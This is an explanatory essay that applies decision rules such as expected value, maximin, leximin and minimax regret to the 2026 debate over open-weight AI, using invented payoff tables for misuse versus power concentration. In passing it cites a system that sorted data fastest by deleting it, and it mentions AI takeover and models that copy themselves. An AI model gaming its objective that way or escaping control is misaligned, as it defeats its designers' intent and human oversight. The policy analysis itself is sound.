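# Decision rules beyond expected value for choosing between AI misuse and AI power concentration

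## Open release, restricted access and the dispute over expected value

A decision rule is a method for choosing among options whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. Under the most familiar rule, maximising expected value, the chooser judges how good each option would be in each way the world may turn out, weights those results by their probabilities and takes the option with the highest average. In the debate over who should have access to powerful AI, nobody has produced probabilities that the other participants accept, so some people use rules that need only rough probabilities or none. Few of them name their rule, so readers often have to infer it from the argument.

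Misuse risk is the danger that many people gain AI capabilities and some use them for mass harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. Power-concentration risk is the danger that the few who control powerful AI use it to gain or keep unaccountable power. Measures that reduce one risk can increase the other. Wide access gives would-be attackers the same tools as everyone else, but restricting access leaves those tools with a handful of companies or states.

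The choice is starkest with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests, so it can refuse some requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its users can train away the refusals, nobody monitors them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-access advocates favour wide availability of powerful models, including open weights, while safety advocates favour testing, delay or limits on access to models with dangerous capabilities.

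### The dispute of July and August 2026

These positions came into conflict in the summer of 2026. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, traced the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories over "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that the first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic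 did not.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers' and that a broad community of researchers can find flaws and build safeguards. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers. They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms and don't rest on a presumption that closed systems are safer.

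Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. His second is misuse, along with models that do not do what their makers intend. He thinks open models may be riskier in this second respect, because guardrails and monitoring work poorly on them and nobody can withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using them would address neither fear, he argued, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all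 sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the claim that broad access favours defenders, finding it at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and deliver.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the most general case for open access on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. A single person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but people would use such an AI to harden every system if everyone had one. In his view, the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He asks for humility about biological misuse because there are few precedents for judging its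 likelihood. He notes that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and would change course if harmful examples began to appear.

The American government has since pursued narrower measures than a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no blanket prohibition by mid-October and no move to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, over distillation. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that they want to bar the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and that they want an American open-weight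 initiative. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen say the models, like telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, are cheap, good enough, and expensive to remove later. They worry about depending on a rival state, which has more to do with who supplies open models than with openness.

The letter, Amodei's reply and Zuckerberg's essay give no probability for either danger and name no decision rule. All the parties worry about concentrated power, but they differ over who might hold it. Amodei's first concern is an authoritarian state. The signatories are concerned about a small group of AI providers, and Zuckerberg adds governments and AI itself. Two people can therefore fear concentrated power equally and still disagree about whether open weights reduce it.

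### An example with invented numbers

A small table makes it possible to run different rules on the same choice. There are two options. Under Open, developers release powerful models with open weights; under Restricted, a few controlled providers keep them. A state is a way the world may turn out to be, and there are three:

- N: neither danger is real.
- M: misuse is real. Enough people would turn a freely available model to mass harm, and defences would fail to stop them.
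- C: controllers abuse power. Those in charge of a restricted technology would use it to entrench themselves.

Each number is a payoff, a score for how good the outcome would be. The numbers are invented, and different numbers could reverse any conclusion drawn from these.

| Option | N | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Restricted | 60 | 50 | 20 |

In N, open release brings the full benefit of competition and research, and restriction gives up much of that benefit without preventing any harm. In M, open release is a disaster, while restriction limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it, because closed models can leak. In C, open release is better because other people hold comparable models and can resist the abusers, who would have no rivals under restriction. For simplicity, the table omits a world in which both dangers are real.

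Let m be the probability of M and c the probability of C, which leaves 1 − m − c for N. The expected values are:

Open: 100(1 − m − c) + 10m + 90c = 100 − 90m − 10c

Restricted: 60(1 − m − c) + 50m + 20c = 60 − 10m − 40c

Open's expected value exceeds Restricted's by 40 − 80m + 30c, so Open scores higher whenever m is below 0.5 + 0.375c. With c at 0.1, Open scores 81 and Restricted 54 if m is 0.2, but Open scores 45 and Restricted 50 if m is 0.6. A higher c raises the break-even value of m. Once c passes about 0.36, Restricted cannot score higher, because m and c would have to add up to more than 1.

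An advocate of restriction will object that a break-even point above one half looks absurdly tolerant of mass harm, but that figure depends on the payoffs. Someone who thinks misuse under open release means a pandemic might score it at −310 instead of 10. Open release then has the higher expected value only if m is below 0.1 + 0.075c. At −3,910, the threshold drops to roughly 1 per cent. A person who considers misuse very unlikely can thus favour restriction on expected value alone.

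The calculation also treats m and c as fixed before anyone chooses. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI risk is like a throw of dice with set odds, because developers and governments change the odds by what they do. An expected value calculation can account for this by giving each option its own probabilities, though it then needs more inputs. Suppose m is 0.6 under both options and c is 0.1 under Open, but restriction attracts people who want to abuse it, which raises c to 0.3 under Restricted. Restricted then falls from 50 to 42, below Open at 45.

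### An argument that counts the dead

People have also done the calculation with actual numbers, and the result does not always favour caution. One argument that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2025 concerns models that can significantly help people with only basic technical training to make biological weapons. Its first premise is that releasing such models with open weights would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if only well-guarded closed models had these abilities. The estimate is very uncertain. Most of it comes from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed about 30 million people. At 1 million to 10 million dollars a life, the annual loss is between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars, which is probably more than the ordinary economic benefits of openness.

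So far the sum favours restriction, but it changes when we include a larger danger, the loss of human control to AI systems. The argument assumes a roughly 30 per cent chance of AI takeover, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes of perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models freely and study their internals, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both effects should lower the chance of takeover a little. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, so if open release cut that figure by only one part in 16,000, it would offset a year of 100,000 deaths.

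Several factors could reverse this conclusion. Better access to closed models for outside safety researchers would reduce the benefit of open ones, as would confidence that companies and governments will handle the later dangers well. With more capable models, the harms probably outweigh the benefits, for instance once a model can significantly speed up AI research or survive and copy itself without help. The argument doesn't support campaigning for or against such releases, because the deaths are a serious harm and the gain is uncertain.

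The calculation depends entirely on the figure of one part in 16,000. Nobody can observe an effect of that size on an event that has never happened, and even its direction is uncertain, because open models may also help outsiders advance AI capabilities in general. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the inputs count as probabilities.

### Whether the probabilities have a basis

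Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing public policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. They give restrictions on open models as an example of a burdensome policy. They argue that a government that asks people to give up a benefit must be able to justify the sacrifice to them, and that a number without a visible basis does not justify it.

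They see only three ways to support a probability estimate for AI extinction. The first is to reason inductively from a reference class of similar past events. Motor insurers do this well, and a different choice of past data might shift their estimates by a fifth or so. For AI extinction, the candidates are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, none of which helps much in predicting whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. The second is to reason deductively from a reliable model. Physicists have such a model for asteroid impacts and can extrapolate the rate of large impacts from thousands of small ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which nobody has comparable equations.

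The remaining way to estimate the risk is subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor look at a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another. Among the AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38 per cent, and the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero. The experts' high estimates were at least 100 times the forecasters' low ones.

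Track records cannot settle who is right. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event and differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this one is worse would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another. In practice, then, nobody would notice if a forecaster systematically exaggerated the probability of rare disasters.

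In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same two authors extend their criticism from probabilities to payoffs. They reject the expected-value method for AI policy, under which a 10 per cent chance of an outcome counts for a tenth of its value. They write that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that limiting the spread of AI might make catastrophe more likely. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be and how much weight to give a restriction on liberty. The two authors want policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if key assumptions prove wrong.

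In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that although extinction by AI may have no precedent, its components do, so forecasters can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. The first component is that someone develops AI with greater general abilities than humans, which forecasters can judge from the fields in which machines already surpass people and from the pace of past breakthroughs. The second is that the system's goals diverge from human ones. Some systems have already done things their designers never intended, such as one that learned to sort data fastest by deleting it. The third is that the less capable species dies out, for which there is the record of species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Tokson adds that governments have long regulated climate change and pandemics on similarly rough estimates,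 and recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

Splitting the question into steps gives critics more specific claims to challenge than a single unexplained number, but it does less to narrow the answer. Suppose an analyst breaks the probability of M into three steps: a group attempts mass harm, an open model enables it to overcome the technical obstacles, and defences fail. If each step, given the ones before, has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.008 and 0.216, a 27-fold range. Whether that matters depends on the payoffs. With the table's original numbers, the break-even point is never below 0.5, so the whole range favours Open and the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate. With misuse scored at −310, the break-even point falls inside the range, so the choice depends on the disputed inputs.

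Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also stronger for extinction than for the two dangers in the table. Cyberattacks are common, biological attacks are rare but real, and the abuse of concentrated power recurs throughout political history. These records provide more evidence for estimating m and c than there is for estimating the probability of extinction. They do not give a rate for events in which powerful AI is a new factor, so Zuckerberg's remark about missing precedents is fair on that point. But the lack of precedents also means that the scarcity of past AI-assisted attacks is weak evidence that future ones are unlikely.

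### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

This dispute rests on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette wheel. Under what later writers call Knightian uncertainty, the chooser can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Ignorance is worse still, because the list of outcomes is incomplete and a payoff table therefore omits any harm that nobody has thought of.

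Deep uncertainty is a broader term that covers situations in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that connects actions to results, or the values used to score those results. Without figures for m and c, the table is a case of Knightian uncertainty, but the real dispute is a case of deep uncertainty because the parties also contest the payoffs. When Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, he is in effect arguing for a lower payoff under Open in M than the letter's signatories would assign. He wants pre-release testing to answer the question, which would move part of the problem towards ordinary risk. Testing can show what a model is able to do, but not how many people would try to use it for an attack or how the controllers of a restricted model would behave in ten years.

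### Why equal probabilities are no escape

A chooser with no reason to think any state more likely than another might give them all equal probability, following the principle of insufficient reason. With a probability of one third each for N, M and C, Open scores 66.7 and Restricted 43.3.

The problem is that the probabilities depend on how the states are listed. A careful analyst might split misuse, M, into three states for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, each with the same payoffs as M. There would then be five states, each with a probability of one fifth. Someone else might keep M as one state and split C into abuse by a company, by a government and by a military faction.

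| Equally likely states | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| N, M, C | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| N, three kinds of misuse, C | 44 | 46 |
| N, M, three kinds of abuse of power | 76 | 34 |

Dividing M makes Restricted the better option without any new evidence. The total probability of misuse rises from one third to three fifths, just past the example's break-even point of 0.575, while that of abuse falls from one third to one fifth. Equal weights still involve a judgement about likelihood, because the choice of categories sets the probabilities. The parties would then have to agree on the right list of categories, and a biosecurity specialist will list several distinct threats where a competition lawyer lists one.

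## Maximin: picking the least bad worst case

A chooser who distrusts every way of assigning probabilities can leave them out. Under maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", the chooser finds the worst payoff of each option and takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald brought the rule into decision theory in the 1940s. If u(a, s) stands for the payoff of option a in state s, an option's score is its lowest payoff across all the states:

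score(a) = min over s of u(a, s)

The chooser takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. In the example, Open's worst payoff is 10, in M, and Restricted's is 20, in C, so Restricted wins. Splitting misuse into biological, chemical and cyber attacks, each with the payoffs of M, doesn't change the answer, because Open's worst payoff is still 10. Maximin therefore avoids the dispute over how to divide the categories, which undermines the use of equal probabilities.

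The choice depends on only two of the six numbers, Open's payoff in M and Restricted's payoff in C, as long as the others stay above them. Open's payoff in N could rise from 100 to 10,000 and Restricted would still win. But if Restricted's payoff in C falls from 20 to 5, Open wins by 10 to 5. The chooser only needs to know which of the two payoffs is lower, which means judging whether a world in which many people use AI for mass harm is worse than one in which the controllers of AI have entrenched themselves. This is far less demanding than assigning a set of probabilities, but the two camps disagree about it.

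Because maximin leaves out probabilities, safeguards can make abuse much less likely without improving an option's worst payoff. Suppose audits, courts and a free press cut the chance of abuse under restriction from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. Restricted's worst payoff would still be 20. It rises only if the safeguards make the abuse milder, or so unlikely that the chooser excludes C. Excluding C would raise Restricted's worst payoff to 50, while excluding M would raise Open's to 90. The chooser therefore still has to judge probability when deciding which states are credible enough to include.

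### Tokson's argument for regulation

Tokson is unusual in naming maximin and applying it to AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can precisely quantify the future costs and benefits of AI.
2. AI nevertheless carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10 per cent or more.
3. When a new technology carries an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers do best to choose the policy with the best worst case.
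4. Regulation would meaningfully reduce that risk.

Tokson concludes that governments should regulate now rather than wait until they can quantify the costs and benefits. His example of a small first step is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor later vetoed it.

The second premise reintroduces probability, because someone must judge that the risk is more than trivial. Tokson also allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms, which is a cost-benefit test that a strict follower of maximin would not apply.

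The larger gap is between the fourth premise and the conclusion. A policy that reduces one catastrophic risk can still have the worse worst case if it creates another, and Tokson never considers that regulation might concentrate power. This omission matters little for a bill like SB 1047, because safety requirements leave many developers in business, but it matters a great deal for the Restricted option, whose worst payoff comes from abuse by the controllers. Tokson's catastrophe also involves an AI system whose goals diverge from human ones. Anyone who uses the argument against open weights has to show that releasing them makes such a system more dangerous, or base the argument on misuse instead.

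### The same rule in defence of open access

Open-access advocates can use maximin too, though readers have to reconstruct the best-known case from Zuckerberg's essay for Meta. He claims that the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to keep their models to themselves, but only "from this perspective", meaning in terms of the balance of power between people and AI.

He argues that because people want incompatible things, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and no technical advance will change that. A laboratory that keeps its best models to itself is on the way to building a system that no other system can check. Its lead could also grow quickly, because a self-improving AI might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power. Its owner could then outmatch everyone else with a fraction of the world's computers. Wide release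 has its own dangers, but he expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and developers to change course if harmful examples appear.

In maximin terms, Zuckerberg's argument is that restriction has the worse worst case, so developers should release their models. He would score Restricted in C below 10 in the table. The essay can also be read in other ways. Much of it concerns the good that AI could do for individuals, which maximin does not count, and by "most dangerous" he may mean likely as well as grave. He also writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue in its development. Falling behind is a different worst case from a laboratory hoarding its models.

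The weakest premise is that people will be able to correct the harms of wide release. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that nobody can fix by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton agrees that concentrated AI power is terrifying, so his objection lowers Open's payoff in M without changing Restricted's payoff in C. If Zuckerberg scores Restricted at 5 in C and Newton persuades him to score Open at 2 in M, maximin favours restriction again.

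Amodei's ranking, with authoritarian dominance first and misuse second, shows why "tyranny is worse" does not automatically favour open release. In his statement for Anthropic, he treats open weights as irrelevant to what he calls his "primary concern". The most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and hands only to the army for drones and to the security ministry for surveillance. That calls for a fourth state, A, in which an authoritarian government dominates whatever other countries do with their own models:

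| Option | N | M | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Restricted | 60 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

Both options now have a worst payoff of 5, so maximin does not favor either one. The measures Amodei wants against this danger, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, are separate options that might raise the payoff in A. Zuckerberg would dispute the equal scores, because he thinks spreading American models widely helps democracies keep their lead. "Primary" may also combine how likely a danger is with how bad it would be, while maximin considers only how bad it would be.

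### Whether tyranny could be worse than extinction

The worst case for M is the death of everyone, and the worst case for C is a permanent world dictatorship. *Existential Risk* (2017), a report from the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, suggests that a long future under a particularly brutal global totalitarian state could arguably be worse than extinction, which many people assume is the worst possible outcome. The report doesn't argue for this at length, but one possible argument is that extinction would end suffering, while such a state could go on inflicting it for thousands of years.

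How bad a tyranny is depends a lot on how long it lasts. The same report notes that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million people but did not last. They struggled to pass power from one leader to the next and had to compete with more liberal and successful countries. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no such competitors. In a 2008 Econlib post about his book chapter on "the totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government to manage catastrophic risks could be helping to create a greater threat. Open-access advocates make a similar complaint about AI restrictions. Caplan's argument isn't maximin, though, because it relies on a probability.

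The usual reply is that tyrannies eventually end, whereas extinction is permanent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than 5 per cent because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a temporary dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it leaves humanity's prospects ruined. If those prospects remain intact, he considers it a dark age, which is terrible but not a permanent loss. Someone who accepts this distinction and expects recovery will usually rank extinction as the worse outcome.

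AI weakens the reply, because it could close the routes by which past tyrannies ended. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting, a government run by AI systems could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler dies, and a single world power would face no foreign enemy. Such a regime could last because, as *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) explains, digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload earlier versions to check that their goals have not drifted. A dictator would not need permanent power at the outset. Ten years in office could help secure twenty more, and by then the technology for permanent rule might exist. The paper treats the lock-in of some lasting political order or set of values this century as at least as likely as extinction, although a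 locked-in order need not be brutal.

Concentrated power could also turn out better than its critics fear. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, considers three reasons it might: AI might make even powerless people rich, rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to repress anyone, and the people who end up in charge might mean well. Hadshar does not find these reasons particularly compelling. Even if they were, they would not matter under maximin, because the rule uses only the worst version of C that the chooser is willing to consider.

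The philosopher Huemer (2020) reaches the opposite ranking in *The Case for Tyranny*. He argues that as technology grows cheaper and more powerful, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity, and that someone among eight billion people will want to. He doubts that governments can foresee every dangerous technology, or that defences can keep up, since destroying things is easier than protecting them. The remaining solution he sees is to monitor everyone closely, including government officials. The essay defends an intrusive state but rejects concentration camps and bans on criticism, so its "tyranny" is far milder than the regime in the Oxford report. Huemer also argues from expected value. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

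The ranking of worst cases depends as much on whether misuse would cause extinction as on how long a tyranny would last. The Global Priorities Project reasoned that a pathogen able to end humanity's long-term prospects would probably have to be extremely infectious, slow to show symptoms, and either extremely lethal or able to destroy fertility. It judged such a pathogen close to impossible to make in 2017 but expected the obstacles to shrink. Someone who thinks misuse would kill millions but leave billions alive can consider permanent tyranny worse without holding any unusual view about extinction.

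Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates AI-enabled totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity and low in plausibility. Martin rates gradual social breakdown as moderate to low in severity and high in plausibility, except that the spread of dangerous weapons has a clearer path to existential catastrophe. These ratings are first impressions, but someone who applied maximin to them would consider only severity and ignore plausibility. Martin also describes how surveillance needed to guard against rogue users of AI could gradually expand into totalitarian control.

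*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If a free future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and forming it has an expected value of 95. The paper uses the case to argue against the principle that people should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The case also counts against maximin, which chooses the government because the worst payoff is 95 with it and 0 without it. Maximin would favour refusal only if the government might become so brutal that life under it would score below zero, and it would then do so however small the chance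 of that outcome.

### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its most influential defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, and argued that they would look first at the worst position. He reserved the rule for situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept the outcomes that the rejected options might bring. The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

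The dispute over AI access only partly meets the condition about probabilities. The historical record gives no rate for either danger, but it may let experts agree on a range. If they agree that the chance of M is between 1 and 5 per cent, maximin ignores that information, while rules that take the worst case over a range of probabilities make some use of it.

Both dangers easily meet the requirement of an unacceptable outcome. But Rawls had in mind a choice between a gamble that could end in disaster and an alternative that could not, and here both options could. Safety advocates can point to the pandemic that Open risks, and open-access advocates can point to the dictatorship that Restricted risks. Maximin still ranks the two options, but it was attractive because it offered a way to rule out disaster, and here it cannot do that.

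The condition about gains above the minimum is the hardest to meet. In the original table, maximin secures a minimum of 20, Restricted's worst case, which represents life under people who have used AI to entrench themselves. Nobody living there would be indifferent to the 90 or 100 that Open might have brought. The open-access version has the same problem, since its guaranteed minimum is 10, which represents mass harm. Zuckerberg expects AI to speed up cures and help people start businesses, and Amodei also values open models that lack dangerous capabilities, so neither thinks a broad restriction would give up only trivial gains.

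Narrower measures come closer to what Rawls described. Under an option called Targeted, developers would test powerful models, hold back only those with dangerous capabilities, and answer to independent overseers. Suppose it scores 95 in N, 80 in M and 85 in C. It guarantees a decent minimum of 80, and a chooser could gain at most 20 more. This roughly satisfies the condition about gains, but maximin is now almost unnecessary, because Targeted also has a higher expected value than Open whenever the probability of misuse exceeds about 7 per cent, whatever the chance of C.

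### Is the rule too cautious?

That result illustrates a common complaint that maximin is plausible only where it is trivial. If people can remove a catastrophic risk with almost no sacrifice, they obviously should, and they don't need a special rule to see that. Real policies usually require larger sacrifices. Supporters of the rule once offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as suitable cases, but both examples now look dated. A ban on modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food, which would be a substantial loss.

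The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin would lead to absurd decisions, and that Rawls's imagined choosers should maximise expected utility. For example, a person who always followed maximin would never cross a busy road to reach a better restaurant, because the worst result of crossing is death and the worst result of staying put is a dull meal. Other economists argued that only someone infinitely averse to risk would refuse every larger gain for the sake of a slightly higher minimum.

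Defenders of maximin can reply that they recommend it for uncertainty, while these examples involve risk, since people know that crossing a road is usually safe. Harsanyi's alternative also fits Rawls's problem better than it fits AI. A person who doesn't know which member of society they will be can sensibly assume an equal chance of being each one, because the members form a natural list. M and C don't form such a list, as the trouble with equal probabilities showed.

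This argument tends to merge the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty with the maximin standard of fairness, which judges a society by its worst-off members. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that the two are very different, and he offered reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. So a person can reject maximin for AI policy and still accept Rawls's view of justice, and an argument for helping the worst-off does not support choosing AI policy by its worst case.

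Some economists deny that uncertainty in this sense exists. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal how likely they think each event is. But an observer could also infer probabilities from a dog backing away from a stranger, and a probability isn't a good basis for policy just because a choice implies it. It is harder to answer the more modest objection that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a rough range.

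That objection applies to the example. Suppose everyone accepted the earlier range for the chance of misuse, 0.008 to 0.216. Expected value favours Open throughout that range, but maximin would still favour Restricted. With the original payoffs, a follower of maximin ignores what little the parties know about probability in order to raise the worst payoff from 10 to 20.

Following the rule strictly can also exhaust a budget. A government might face twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty lesser but still very serious hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If each catastrophe is expensive to prevent, the government might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain.

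None of this proves maximin irrational. A chooser without probabilities can still ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what they would give up to avoid it. In the original table, choosing Restricted improves the worst payoff by 10 but gives up 40 if neither danger is real, which looks like a poor trade. If Open scores −310 in M, Restricted improves the worst payoff by 330 and still gives up only 40, so maximin looks much more sensible. This reasoning requires the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, so the parties would have to agree on how much worse a pandemic is than a dictatorship, which is harder than agreeing on which is worse.

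### Leximin and Hurwicz's rule

Leximin breaks ties between options with the same worst payoff. The chooser lists each option's payoffs from worst to best, compares the lists one place at a time, and picks the option that is better at the first difference. In theories of justice, the same procedure ranks people instead of states, so a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off member, then for the second worst-off, and so on.

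It breaks the tie in Amodei's case. With the fourth state included, Open's payoffs from worst to best are 5, 10, 90 and 100, and Restricted's are 5, 20, 50 and 60. The worst payoffs are equal, but Restricted's second-worst payoff is higher. Someone who thinks an authoritarian power is the gravest danger, and that open weights neither help nor hinder that power, would therefore decide by comparing misuse with abuse at home.

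Unlike maximin, leximin can depend on how the chooser divides up the states. In the original three states, suppose Restricted scores 10 in C, the same as Open in M. From worst to best, Open's scores are 10, 90, 100 and Restricted's are 10, 50, 60, so Open wins on the second-worst score. If the chooser splits misuse into three kinds of attack, Open's scores become 10, 10, 10, 90, 100 and Restricted's become 10, 50, 50, 50, 60, so Restricted wins. The dispute between the biosecurity specialist and the competition lawyer over categories therefore matters again, but only when the options' worst scores tie.

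The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for people who find maximin too gloomy. The chooser puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on an option's worst payoff and the remaining 1 − w on its best, then takes the option with the higher total. A weight of 1 gives maximin. A weight of 0 gives maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. In the original example:

Open: 10w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 90w

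Restricted: 20w + 60(1 − w) = 60 − 40w

Open scores higher as long as 40 is greater than 50w, which means for any weight below 0.8. Only a very pessimistic chooser would pick Restricted. The threshold moves a long way when a single payoff changes:

| Change to the original example | Open wins when the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|
| None | below 0.8 |
| Restricted scores 5 in C | anything from 0 to 1 |
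| Restricted scores 95 in N | below 0.33 |
| Open scores −310 in M | below about 0.11 |
| Open scores −3,910 in M | below about 0.01 |

The third row shows that even a fairly optimistic chooser can favour restriction if it gives up little of the benefit of AI, an effect that maximin does not capture. Safety advocates therefore gain by showing that their measures preserve most of that benefit, and open-access advocates gain by refuting this.

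The weight describes the chooser's temperament rather than a probability, and no test of a model can reveal the right value. An individual can pick a weight to suit themselves, but a government has to pick one for citizens who differ in how much danger they will tolerate, and it has no obvious way to justify 0.7 over 0.9. Hurwicz's rule also uses only the best and worst payoffs. If Open's payoff in C fell from 90 to 11, its score would not change, even though open release would no longer offer much protection against people who abuse concentrated power.

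## Minimax regret: picking the smallest worst mistake

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proposed the best-known rival to maximin in 1951, in a review of a book by Wald. Lecture notes from cemmap, a research centre for econometrics in London, quote his complaint that Wald's rule is "ultra-pessimistic" and can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they gather. Savage's alternative starts from the mistakes a chooser might make. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a state and the best payoff available in that state. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols:

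regret(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

score(a) = max over s of regret(a, s)

Here b stands for any option on the list, including a itself, and the lowest score wins. In the example, the best available payoffs are 100 in N, 50 in M and 90 in C. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives the regrets:

| Option | N | M | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
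| Restricted | 40 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Open wins under minimax regret, although Restricted wins under maximin on the same numbers. Maximin compares payoffs from different worlds, Open's 10 in M and Restricted's 20 in C. Minimax regret first compares the options within each world. If misuse is real, releasing the models scores 40 points less than restricting them. If the controllers would abuse their power, restricting the models scores 70 points less than releasing them, so restricting risks the bigger mistake.

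The choice switches to Restricted if Open's payoff in M falls below −20. At −20, Open's regret in M is 70, equal to Restricted's largest regret, and it grows as the payoff falls further. Scoring misuse at −310, as in the earlier variation, gives Open a regret of 360.

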